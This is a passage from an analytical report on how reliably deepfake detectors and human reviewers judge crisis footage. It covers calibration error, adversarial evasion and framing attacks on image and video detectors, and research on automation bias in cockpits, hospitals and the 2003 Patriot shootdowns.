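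A high AUC did not guarantee a useful verdict. The commercial service Hive had an AUC of 0.90 but flagged only 30% of the fakes at its standard threshold, and TruthScan had an AUC of 0.92 but flagged 35%. If a tool misses 70% of fakes, getting no flag lowers a 20% estimate that an image is fake only to 15%. Neither service flagged any of the 21 genuine images, but that is too few images to show that a flag is almost conclusive. A tool that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 21.

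The same test shows why a vendor's accuracy figure needs scrutiny. The general-purpose model GLM-5.2 flagged all 21 genuine images as fake and was still right 71% of the time, because most of the images were fake. Calling every image fake would have scored 79%.

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested detectors on images closer to those seen in a crisis. Working for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, they took 15 genuine images connected with the Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth. They used AI to make two altered copies of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one with a changed meaning, for instance showing a missile striking a ship or smoke over a nuclear facility. They then ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest versions of five public tools.

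| Tool | Genuine images flagged | Lightly enhanced images flagged | Images with changed meaning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |

The article gives Hive's result as both nine images and 73%, but 73% of 15 would be eleven. Across the five tools, 13% of the results for untouched images were false alarms. In 35 of the 45 cases, at least one tool disagreed with the others. With only 15 images in each group, the ranking of the products could easily change in a repeat, though Hive and Sightengine had results similar to those Deshmukh and colleagues found, with no false alarms and many misses.

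The column for enhanced images matters most to a government. The tools together flagged about 63% of the images with better lighting and about 75% of those with a changed meaning. Some of the tools are meant to flag any use of AI, so many of these flags were correct by their makers' standards. But an official wants to know whether an edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 for that question. ScamAI flagged the harmless versions more often than the misleading ones.

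### Expected calibration error

AUC and error rates leave open whether a score of 0.9 deserves to be read as a 90% chance. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the test files into groups by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of fakes in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of files in the group) × |average score − share that are fake|

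Suppose a detector scores 100 videos, of which 37 are fake.

| Average score in group | Videos | Actually fake | Share fake | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.14, so its scores are off by 14 percentage points on average. But they are off by 30 points for the videos it rates most certainly fake, which are the ones a government would be most inclined to denounce.

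Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the mix of real and fake files. If a detector gives every file a score near 0.38, its ECE is 0.45 on a collection in which 83% of the files are fake and 0.12 on one in which half are fake.

By BitMind's figures, its detector's calibration varied widely between datasets. The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.03 and 0.09 on most collections and 0.083 on the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* videos, but 0.479 on a large set of face swaps that included shrunken and compressed copies. The company does not correct the detector's raw scores.

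### Calibration across generators

A developer can correct poor calibration by fitting a calibrator, a formula that converts each raw score into a better probability, on files with known labels. Biswas found that this correction often fails on unfamiliar fakes. The test used Xception, a standard image model trained to recognise face swaps, on genuine still frames and fake ones from 21 generators, nearly all of which are in a public collection called DF40. Biswas fitted one calibrator on six face-swap generators, then applied it unchanged to all 21.

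The mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.033 where the detector's AUC was above 0.85 and 0.451 where the AUC was below 0.60. Three different kinds of calibrator gave nearly identical errors, so a more sophisticated formula would probably not have helped. The age of a generator was a poor guide to how well the detector handled it. The detector had an AUC of 0.943 on BlendFace, a face-swap program from 2023, and 0.470 on Wav2Lip, a lip-sync program from 2019.

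The detector's average raw score fell on files from generators it could not recognise. Most of these files were fakes, so it was mainly giving fakes low scores. Cakiroglu and colleagues had found the opposite problem with genuine political footage, which their detectors flagged too often. Detectors can score unfamiliar fakes too low and unfamiliar genuine footage too high, and changing the threshold cannot correct both errors.

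Recalibrating the scores for a new generator took few labelled frames. When Biswas fitted a fresh calibrator to each generator's own frames, the ECE fell to between 0.008 and 0.060 in all 61 pairings of a detector with a generator. About 100 labelled frames were enough to bring the typical ECE down to between 0.03 and 0.05. Those frames were sampled from a large pool, and 100 neighbouring frames from one video would be much less informative.

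*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found a broadly similar pattern in ordinary image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. Recalibration cut one model's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar photographs. The benefit shrank as the researchers blurred and corrupted the photographs more heavily, and for one model, EVA, the recalibrated scores were worse than the raw ones. A vendor's claim that its scores are calibrated therefore holds only for material like that used for the calibration.

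The exact numbers from Biswas warrant more caution. The study has a single author, the frames show faces, and 83% of the test files were fake. As the example of the constant score shows, an error of 0.451 on such a set could be much smaller on a balanced one. Biswas repeated the analysis of raw scores on balanced samples, and error still rose steeply as competence fell. The repeat analysis did not include the frozen calibrator, which was tested with only one detector. None of the generators is newer than 2024.

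The study also needed a serious correction, because an earlier version wrongly reported that even labels from the right generator could not repair a weak detector's scores. Biswas traced the mistake to the software, which grouped files with identical scores in the order they appeared in the data. Since the data listed genuine and fake files separately, whole groups contained only one kind. In one case the program reported an error of 0.268 when the true figure was 0.008. Biswas published the mistake and fixed the method, but given this history, someone else should repeat the result before a government relies on its exact figures.

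### Why calibration adds no discriminating power

A calibrator uses only the score, so it must give the same new number to a genuine video and a fake that both score 0.9. In the example of 100 videos, a perfect calibrator would change the scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The ECE would fall to zero, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the videos would not change. The 12 fakes and 8 genuine videos in the top group would still share one score. No video would score above 0.6, so an official who needs 95% confidence could never get it from this detector.

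A detector with no skill can be perfectly calibrated if it gives every file the base rate as its score. On Biswas's collection, that score would be 0.83, which is accurate for the collection as a whole but useless for judging any one file. Once the analysts replaced the collection's base rate with their own 20%, their estimate for every file would be 20%. The detector came close to this case on images from the generator PixArt. Using PixArt labels for calibration reduced the ECE from 0.514 with the frozen calibrator to 0.024, but the detector's AUC on those images was 0.433, slightly worse than guessing.

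The exception is a detector that ranks files backwards, so that fakes reliably score lower than genuine ones. A calibrator fitted on labelled examples can reverse the ranking. The scores already contained the information, but without labels nobody would know to reverse them.

Biswas measured calibration and resolution separately. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed shares of fakes, and recalibrating with labelled examples made it good at almost any level of detector skill. Resolution is how much the share of fakes differs from one group of scores to the next. It correlated strongly and positively with AUC (0.84 to 0.92 for the three detectors in the study). Recalibration can stop a weak detector from misleading its user, but giving the user more information takes a better detector or different evidence.

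### A warning without labels

Since labels are usually missing when a new generator appears, it would help to know from the scores alone that a detector is out of its depth. Biswas tested the entropy of the scores, a measure of how undecided they are. For a score p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a detector's score is highest, at 1 bit, when the score is 0.5. It falls to 0.47 at a score of 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. If a detector usually gives scores near 0 or 1 but gives scores near 0.5 to a whole batch of files from one source, it may not be able to detect that source's fakes.

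In the study, 14 of the 21 generators had an expected calibration error above 0.1 with the frozen calibrator. For the Xception detector, average entropy separated these from the other seven with an AUC of 0.99. The link between entropy and competence was about as strong for a second detector and clearly weaker for a third, but it ran in the same direction for all three. Another signal, the distance between the new scores and the scores on familiar files, worked well for Xception but pointed the wrong way for the other two detectors, so a user who adopted it based on one test could trust the wrong files.

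Entropy is useful only over a batch of frames, because for a single frame it gives the same information as the distance of the score from 0.5, which the user can already see. Each batch in the study contained thousands of frames from one generator. A government might assemble something similar if one account had posted dozens of clips, but a single video of a strike shows one scene, and its frames resemble each other. Genuine footage that is dark or blurred could also produce scores near 0.5, and entropy would give no warning if a detector confidently classified every fake from a new generator as real.

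Farooq, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning*, propose a warning that works on a single file. Their detector analyzes a face's general appearance, the consistency of its expression and pose, and its fine image statistics, and outputs higher uncertainty when these analyses conflict. They report better calibration on unfamiliar collections. The method depends on facial features, so it has no direct use for a video of an explosion.

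### Detectors and unaided people

Officials who distrust a detector may rely on their own judgement instead. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of how well people recognise deepfakes. With still faces, some studies found accuracy no better than chance and others found 60 to 65%. With videos, accuracy ranged from 58 to 89%, and in one study people recognised only a quarter of the most difficult fakes. An earlier comparison by Groh and colleagues found people and a detector about equally accurate.

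A more recent comparison seems to favour people by a wide margin. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, showed 271 online volunteers silent five-second clips of faces and ran ten detectors on the same clips. The volunteers' AUC was 0.93, while the detectors' ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The detectors date from 2018 to 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best current products perform.

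The human figure also reflects the averaged ratings of a group rather than the score of a typical person. Each volunteer rated 20 of 320 clips, and the researchers averaged the roughly 17 ratings for each clip before computing the AUC. Averaging cancels many individual mistakes. If 17 people each had a 65% chance of being right and judged independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Even so, the averaged ratings identified fewer than half of the fakes from the most advanced generators in the study.

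The result therefore supports asking many people separately more than trusting one official's judgment. Advisers who watch a clip together and discuss it lose much of the benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Individuals do not perform well in studies that score them separately, such as *DF26*, where volunteers caught barely half of the fakes.

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested the most detectors, comparing 95 of them with 200 human raters. According to Biswas's summary, the detectors' confidence was poorly calibrated and a weak guide to whether their verdicts were correct. Confidence was slightly more informative in Biswas's own data, where Xception was wrong on 33.4% of all frames and still wrong on 20.6% of the two-fifths it was most confident about.

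Trained analysts probably do better than either, though the evidence is indirect. Chandra and colleagues estimate that specialists are right at least 90% of the time on their collection, and no commercial tool matched that. They base the estimate on how often their own labellers agreed, but people can agree on a wrong answer. The labellers also had help, since they could search for the original recording and read fact-checkers' findings, and for some audio files they considered commercial detectors' verdicts.

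### Explosions, drone footage and satellite images

Most of this evidence concerns faces. Chandra and colleagues removed images and videos without photorealistic faces before testing, so even their collection of fakes from social media contains no plain footage of a missile landing. Some of the remaining fakes altered an object, a location or a body instead of a face, and open-source detectors were about 17% less accurate on them than on other videos. Retraining widened the gap to about 35%, presumably because the new examples mostly trained the detectors on faces.

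Detection may still work on other footage even if it does poorly on faces. A detector that examines the whole frame does not need a face, and text-to-video generators leave traces in smoke and rubble as well as in skin. BitMind's general video detector had an AUC of 0.918 on about 2,000 clips from a collection built around text-to-video systems. It flagged 84% of the fakes and 16% of the genuine clips, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 5.3. That ratio may not carry over to a crisis, given the sharp drop in performance that Liang and colleagues found on generated scenes of war and disaster.

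Satellite images raise a different problem, because the easiest way to fake one is to alter a small part of a genuine one, for example by adding a plume of smoke over a nuclear facility. Deshmukh and colleagues describe small AI edits to real photographs as the hardest type in their collection because, as in a face swap, most of the pixels are genuine. BitMind's image detector separated such edits from genuine images well, with AUCs around 0.98. At its standard threshold, though, it caught only 41 to 53% of the edits made by four programs that fill in part of a picture, and a lower threshold would have caught more. Sightengine missed ten of the 15 images whose meaning the NewsGuard team had changed.

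Detectors can also mistake genuine images from a war zone for fakes. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false alarms, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Drone footage also has on-screen text, such as coordinates and altitude, and in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on images with text over them. Satellite companies sharpen and resample their images before release, which may disturb the fine statistics that detectors use. NewsGuard's 15 genuine images included some satellite views, but the published results do not report them separately.

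A government could fill part of this gap before a crisis by running a detector on several hundred of its own genuine strike and surveillance clips, after sending them through the messaging apps and platforms that such videos usually pass through. If the tool flagged none of 300 clips, a false positive rate above 1% would be unlikely, and a flag is strong evidence only if that rate is low. The detection rate is harder to establish. Staff can generate fake explosion videos with public tools, but an opponent may use a different generator or choose a clip after checking that the detector doesn't flag it, so the detector will probably catch a smaller share of fakes in a crisis than in the test.

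## Robustness tests against deliberate interference

An opponent who can choose which clip to release can also alter it until the detector's verdict changes. The aim may be to get a fake past the detector, which researchers call evasion, or to have genuine footage labelled as fake. Robustness tests measure how much such changes worsen a detector's error rates. Researchers run the detector on genuine and fake files, alter the files within a fixed limit, run it again and compare the results. The limit is usually the largest change allowed to any one pixel, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. A change of one or two steps is hard to see.

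### What the opponent knows

Testers usually assume one of three kinds of attacker. The first has the detector, including all its internal settings, and can calculate which changes to a file would alter the score. The second can only submit files and read the scores. The third has no access and prepares alterations against other detectors, hoping that the target detector shares their weaknesses.

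A hostile state could have a copy of a detector, be able only to query it, or have no access to it. Many detectors are public, so a government that relies on one should assume its opponent has a copy. Anyone can query a commercial product on open sale, and BitMind lets outsiders query the exact version it evaluated in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* to verify the results. An opponent lacks access only if a government built the tool for itself and shares it with nobody, and an intelligence service might still steal it.

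### Measured losses

Carlini and Farid (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. With full access to a published image detector, they changed each pixel value in the fakes by at most one step, which reduced the detector's AUC from about 0.96 to 0.0005. This means the detector scored nearly every altered fake as more likely to be genuine than nearly every real image. Without access to the detector, they developed the attack on a weaker one of their own and still reduced the published detector's AUC to 0.22.

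Later tests covered more detectors. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven, and *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested four, along with the commercial service Hive. Both studies altered genuine images as well as fakes to make the detectors misclassify them.

| Image detectors tested | Opponent's access | Largest change per pixel | AUC before | AUC after |
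|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 2020 | Full | 1 step | 0.96 | 0.0005 |
| The same detector | None | 1 step | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Seven detectors | Full | 16 steps | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| The same seven | None | 16 steps | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Four detectors (average) | Scores only | 8 steps | 0.875 | 0.738 |
| The same four (average) | None | 8 steps | 0.875 | 0.000 |
| Hive | None | 8 steps | 0.989 | 0.766 |

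The opponent who could see only scores did less damage than the one with no access, partly because the test allowed no more than 500 queries per image. An opponent who made more queries might do more damage. The 16-step changes are large enough that a careful analyst might notice them. Random noise of the same size reduced the seven detectors' AUC by 10 to 16%, while the deliberate changes reduced it by 65 to 87%, so degraded image quality alone does not explain the damage.

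The small alterations remained effective when Mavali and colleagues simulated the shrinking and compression that social media platforms typically apply to uploads. The average AUC of the four detectors recovered only to 0.015. Much harsher processing raised it to 0.28, compared with 0.67 for untampered images that had gone through the same processing. Hive held up better, but at a threshold that flags 5% of genuine images, the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 30% after the alterations. The test used only 200 images, and the company confirmed the result.

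Video detectors were at least as fragile in the tests by Cakiroglu and colleagues, who assumed an opponent with full access to the detectors. After changes of one step per pixel, each of the six published detectors flagged at most 4.5% of the political fakes. After two-step changes, one of them still flagged 72% of the fakes in one general collection but only 6% in another, so a good robustness score on one collection may not carry over to others.

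These failures depend on a clip's margin, which is the distance between its score and the threshold, and an alteration's reach, which is the furthest it can move that score. A flagged fake stays flagged only if its margin is at least as large as the reach. If the threshold is 5 on a detector's raw scale and a fake scores 8, its margin is 3. If a one-step change can lower the score by at most 0.6, the fake should keep its flag until the changes reach about five steps, because reach grows almost in proportion to the size of the change. For STREAM, one of the published detectors, the typical fake would lose its flag at 0.08 of a step, which is less than the smallest change a file can store. Officials see the score but not the reach, so even a score far above the threshold does not show that the verdict would hold after tampering.

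*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Eddoubi et al., 2026) reports that detectors' calibration collapsed on altered images, so that they gave wrong answers with high confidence. One example is an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly affected the stock market in 2023. The commercial detector Sightengine rated the original picture as fake with 70% confidence. After the picture was altered to fool a different detector, Sightengine rated it as real with 91% confidence.

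### What defences recovered

Cakiroglu and colleagues also built a hardened detector, Tau-Anchor. They started with an image model already trained on altered pictures, then trained it further on altered videos, both genuine and generated. Tau-Anchor flagged 77.9% of the political fakes before any interference and 66.8% after an opponent with full access made two-step changes. The interference also raised its false positive rate from 8% to 14%.

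For a video with a 20% chance of being fake, a flag from Tau-Anchor would raise the estimate to 71% if nobody had altered any files. If the opponent had altered every file, genuine and fake, a flag would raise it only to 54%, which is still useful. By contrast, the published detector that did best on unaltered clips passed every fake and flagged every genuine clip after one-step changes.

The team tested its own defence, so outsiders may find weaknesses it missed. However, two stronger methods of interference broke only one more of 196 fakes after two-step changes. Hardening also does not solve distribution shift. On the official speeches from the *DF26* study, Tau-Anchor's AUC was 0.715 before any interference, compared with 0.941 on the team's own collection.

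A less demanding defence replaces the general-purpose model inside an existing detector with a hardened one. Under the strongest interference that Mavali and colleagues tried, this raised one detector's AUC from 0.001 to 0.722, but it lowered the AUC on untouched images from 0.914 to 0.844. A government that faces a capable state should probably still use the hardened model, though one that expects mostly clumsy fakes might reasonably decline it.

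Some defences work only against the interference their designers anticipated. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, modified a detector to use statistical traces that they expected forgers to overlook. On one existing set of altered images, its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 97.15%. They left out sets made by adding noise because they judged the pictures too degraded. Cakiroglu and colleagues later retrained the method for video and altered clips to defeat it. It flagged 2% of fakes after one-step changes and none after two-step changes. The comparison isn't quite fair to a method designed for still images, but the second test better represents an opponent who studies the defence.

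### Genuine footage that reads as fake

In the 2020 work, Carlini and Farid had to change just under 7% of the pixels to get half of the real images flagged as fake, but only 1% to get half of the fakes through. That difference offers little protection against false flags now. In the 2026 video tests, one-step changes made four of the six published detectors flag nearly every genuine political clip. Hive showed the same weakness on one of the two image sets it was tested on. At the company's suggested threshold, it still caught 82% of the altered fakes but flagged about 31% of the altered genuine photographs. With those error rates, a flag would raise a 20% estimate that an image is fake only to 40%.

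Resistance to framing can also be misleading, because a detector that rarely flags anything is hard to frame. One hardened detector flagged only 10% of genuine clips after four-step changes, fewer than Tau-Anchor, but at the same threshold it caught only 18% of unaltered fakes.

To make a detector flag a genuine recording as fake, an opponent has to get an altered copy to the analysts. A government may be able to avoid this deception by obtaining the file from the person who filmed it or finding an earlier upload. If an early copy passes and a later one is flagged, the difference is a reason to suspect tampering, though ordinary processing can also change the detector's result.

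Detectors can flag genuine footage as fake even when no opponent has interfered. The published video detectors flagged too much real political footage in general, and they flagged between 15.9% and 25.9% of the State Department clips. One hardened detector, using the threshold from its training, flagged 35.1% of all the real political clips.

Compression and resizing can make detectors less accurate, sometimes by making them miss fakes rather than flag real footage. BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.936 on a collection of face images, 0.855 after compression and 0.799 after shrinking. Liang and colleagues simulated the reposting of crisis videos by re-encoding them, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding a news badge. General-purpose AI models with extra training in detection flagged 46.0% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after, and they passed most of the genuine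 clips. Adding the badge to re-encoded clips cut detection by more than half. For these models, a much-reposted fake that passes as real is a bigger danger than a genuine clip flagged as fake. Other detectors responded differently, and a few improved slightly.

AI enhancement is more likely to cause false alarms, because the software adds detail that the camera did not record. BitMind's detector did better on its face images after an AI tool had sharpened them, with an AUC of 0.996, perhaps because the tool left traces of its own. Such traces could also appear in a genuine recording that has been upscaled to make a dark or distant scene clearer. A detector trained on decoder traces, like that of Yermakov and colleagues, might flag it because the detector was trained to find such traces. There seems to be no false positive rate for enhanced video, and the nearest measurement is NewsGuard's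 test of enhanced still images.

People also mistake real footage for generated footage. When twenty reviewers judged clips for Liang and colleagues without knowing their source, they called real crisis footage generated 22.8% of the time.

### Footage that is partly real

In January 2026, hours after US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, altered videos of the operation spread online. In one, somebody used Grok, X's AI model, to add explosions to a clip that apparently showed US helicopters over Caracas at night, according to *AI images of Maduro's apprehension spreading rapidly*, an article on the German technology news site heise. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh identified the alteration.

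The article gives no detector's verdict on the clip, and either verdict could have misled an official. Flagging the clip could have led them to doubt the helicopters, which were probably real, while passing it could have led them to accept the false explosions. The United States did strike targets in and around the city, so even the false part of the video resembled something that had happened. A leader would need separate answers about the aircraft, the explosions, the place and the time, which a single score for the whole file cannot give.

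A detector may also never examine a short alteration. BitMind's standard mode looks at about 16 frames of a video. If those frames are evenly spaced over a two-minute clip, they are 7.5 seconds apart, and a three-second explosion added to the clip has a 60% chance of falling between them. The company offers a slower mode that covers the whole clip, but did not use it for its published results.

Genuine material can also make a fake harder to detect when a generator builds on it. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the detection models flagged 70.5% of clips generated from a text description alone, 42.7% of those generated from a real first frame, and 28.3% of those generated from real first and last frames. Seven conventional detectors showed no such steady decline, but they performed close to chance or worse throughout. An opponent with one authentic photograph of a border post could therefore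 evade some tools more easily than an opponent with no genuine material.

### Whether secrecy protects a detector

Keeping a detector private stops an opponent from calculating changes against it or testing files on it, but not from practising on similar tools. Carlini and Farid argued on these grounds that a defence that depends on keeping its details secret is worth little. The table supports them, since an opponent with no access severely degraded every group of detectors.

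The alterations did more damage when the hidden detector closely resembled the stand-ins used to prepare them. When Eddoubi and colleagues prepared alterations against a single detector, at least one of the other six was almost unaffected each time. Alterations prepared against several detectors at once cut the AUC of every left-out detector by 55 to 98%. Hive may have lost less than the four academic detectors because it differs more from public ones, whereas those four were all trained on the same collection of images. A government probably gains little by using a public detector and hiding that it does so. It may gain more by training an unusual detector on its own material, although no test here measured that directly.

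Carlini and Farid argue that a forger who can respond to a detector already in use has the advantage for hours to days, but that over months or years the defender gains it by learning the forger's methods and going back to find the fakes. A government should therefore keep every file it assessed in a crisis and run it through later detectors, although this will not help a leader who has to decide within hours.

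Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring a detector's error rates and allies from checking its results. A government could reduce this problem by letting a cleared outside team test the detector for both evasion and framing, at the threshold its analysts use, without publishing the tool.

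## Simulator studies and accident investigations on overreliance

A detector's error rates show how much weight its result deserves. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how much weight people give to automated advice, first in simulated cockpits and later in hospitals. Those studies did not involve deepfake detectors, but the participants faced a similar problem of weighing a machine's output against other evidence in limited time.

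### A simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes its design most fully. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid gave 88 correct instructions, missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

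The aided students overlooked 41% of the six events that the aid missed, compared with 3% for the unaided students. (The report gives the aided group's detection rate as 65%, but the average it lists implies 59%.) The aided students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have exposed the mistake, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

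The aid still improved their results overall.

| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid missed the event or was wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students got about 11 more events right because of the aid and about six more wrong. If they had kept relying on it as much, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about one event in five. The best commercial video detector that Chandra and colleagues tested was wrong on 22% of files, but the break-even point for videos is probably different. Students reading a gauge without an aid are nearly always right, while people judging videos on their own are right less often, and an aid can make more mistakes and still be useful when people do worse without it.

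The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it more than their own opinion of it justified, so they do not fit Horowitz's picture of people who treat an 80% accurate algorithm as if it were 95% accurate. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. Researchers who survey officials about whether they trust a detector could easily miss this kind of reliance.

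Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Kate Goddard, who reviewed 74 studies of the subject, reports in her doctoral thesis that the pilots missed 55% of the events that the automation did not report. Accounts of their commission errors conflict. Goddard gives a rate of zero, but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey write in a 2010 review that every pilot obeyed a false engine-fire warning and shut down a healthy engine.

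### Attention and complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains overreliance mainly through attention. People with several tasks have to choose what to look at, and checking something a machine already monitors usually turns up nothing, so they check less. This usually does no harm, and each uneventful day makes the next check seem less necessary, until they notice a failure and start checking more again. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

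The main evidence on overreliance is an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants flew a simulator while automation monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who use a tool that performs consistently for months may therefore be less likely to notice when it fails.

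Some people see data that contradict an automated aid and follow the aid anyway. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who noticed that the patient's medication record and the screen of the drug-dispensing cabinet named different drugs, but believed the screen. The patient received a heart drug instead of the anti-seizure drug Dilantin and had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse the next morning.

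Attention cannot fully explain automation bias, which also appears when people have only one task. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) screened 890 papers and kept 40 in which people could have checked the automation and done the task themselves. The single tasks in which they found the bias typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and advice that was hard to check. A video with a detector's score beside it is more like a medical scan than a gauge, and scans are harder to check.

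### How often people follow bad advice

How often people over-rely on automated advice depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields with a focus on healthcare. Most studies showed that decision aids improved performance overall, but they often overlooked the new errors that the aids introduced. Goddard's thesis pools four medical studies, three on reading heart traces and one on nurses checking drug orders. Clinicians who saw wrong computer advice made the matching error in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for clinicians who did not see it. Wrong advice raised the risk of that error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

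The 42% matters because many studies measure automation bias as agreement with wrong advice. Hard cases mislead both people and machines, and in these four studies most of the agreement would have happened without the advice. A stricter measure counts only people who had the right answer and then changed it to match the machine. PSQH, citing Goddard and colleagues, reports that this happens in 6 to 11% of cases. Lyell and Coiera criticize the studies they reviewed because few tested the bias against a control group.

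Some controlled experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product that erred on 30% of scans would soon lose its users, but ten correct suggestions built enough trust to outlast several wrong ones. A short vendor demonstration could include about ten correct answers.

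*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulated prescribing task in which omission errors rose by 25 to 33% when the software failed to warn of a dangerous prescription. More than half the participants made commission errors after false alerts. Prescribers spent less time looking at drug references when they had the software, although correct alerts helped them greatly.

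Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviews 35 newer experiments with 19,774 participants. It identifies trust and task complexity as the main causes of the bias, and heavy workload and time pressure as factors that make it worse. It found that professional experience and knowledge of the subject were the most protective, while high stakes seemed to make little difference. However, neither task complexity nor interruptions changed the bias in the prescribing experiment, so the evidence on complexity is less consistent than the review suggests. The reviewers searched for studies that used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so their sample probably contains more positive findings than a broader one would.

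Three of the 35 studies, one of them with 124 police officers, found no general automation bias. Participants followed advice that matched what they already believed and discounted the rest. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports four medical studies with 330 clinicians, some of whom stuck to their own first answer while others gave way to the AI. For a government, selective acceptance may be more dangerous than general overreliance. Officials would welcome a detector's finding that footage of their own forces shelling a hospital is fake, and they may accept it from a tool they would have questioned had it judged the footage real.

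Goddard's thesis reports that complacency grows when an aid is highly but not perfectly reliable, and that people sometimes perform better with a less reliable one because they keep watching it. The more reliable aid can still be the better choice. Suppose a detector is right on 99% of files and officials follow 90% of its errors. It misleads them on 0.9% of files, compared with 10% for a detector that is wrong on 20% of files and whose errors they follow half the time. But if a new generator cuts the first detector's accuracy to 75% and officials still follow 90% of its errors, it will mislead them on 22.5% of files. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of the same problem in medicine, where a usually reliable system may keep giving confident answers on unfamiliar cases and a busy doctor may not question them.

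### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented cases outside the laboratory come from air defence. The Patriot is an American missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks and can recommend an attack or launch one automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British board of inquiry, the computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its path met the system's very broad criteria for one. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They could not ask their battalion headquarters because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit.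 They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. It also criticised the crew's training, which had covered generic threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq and had not taught them to spot false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down.

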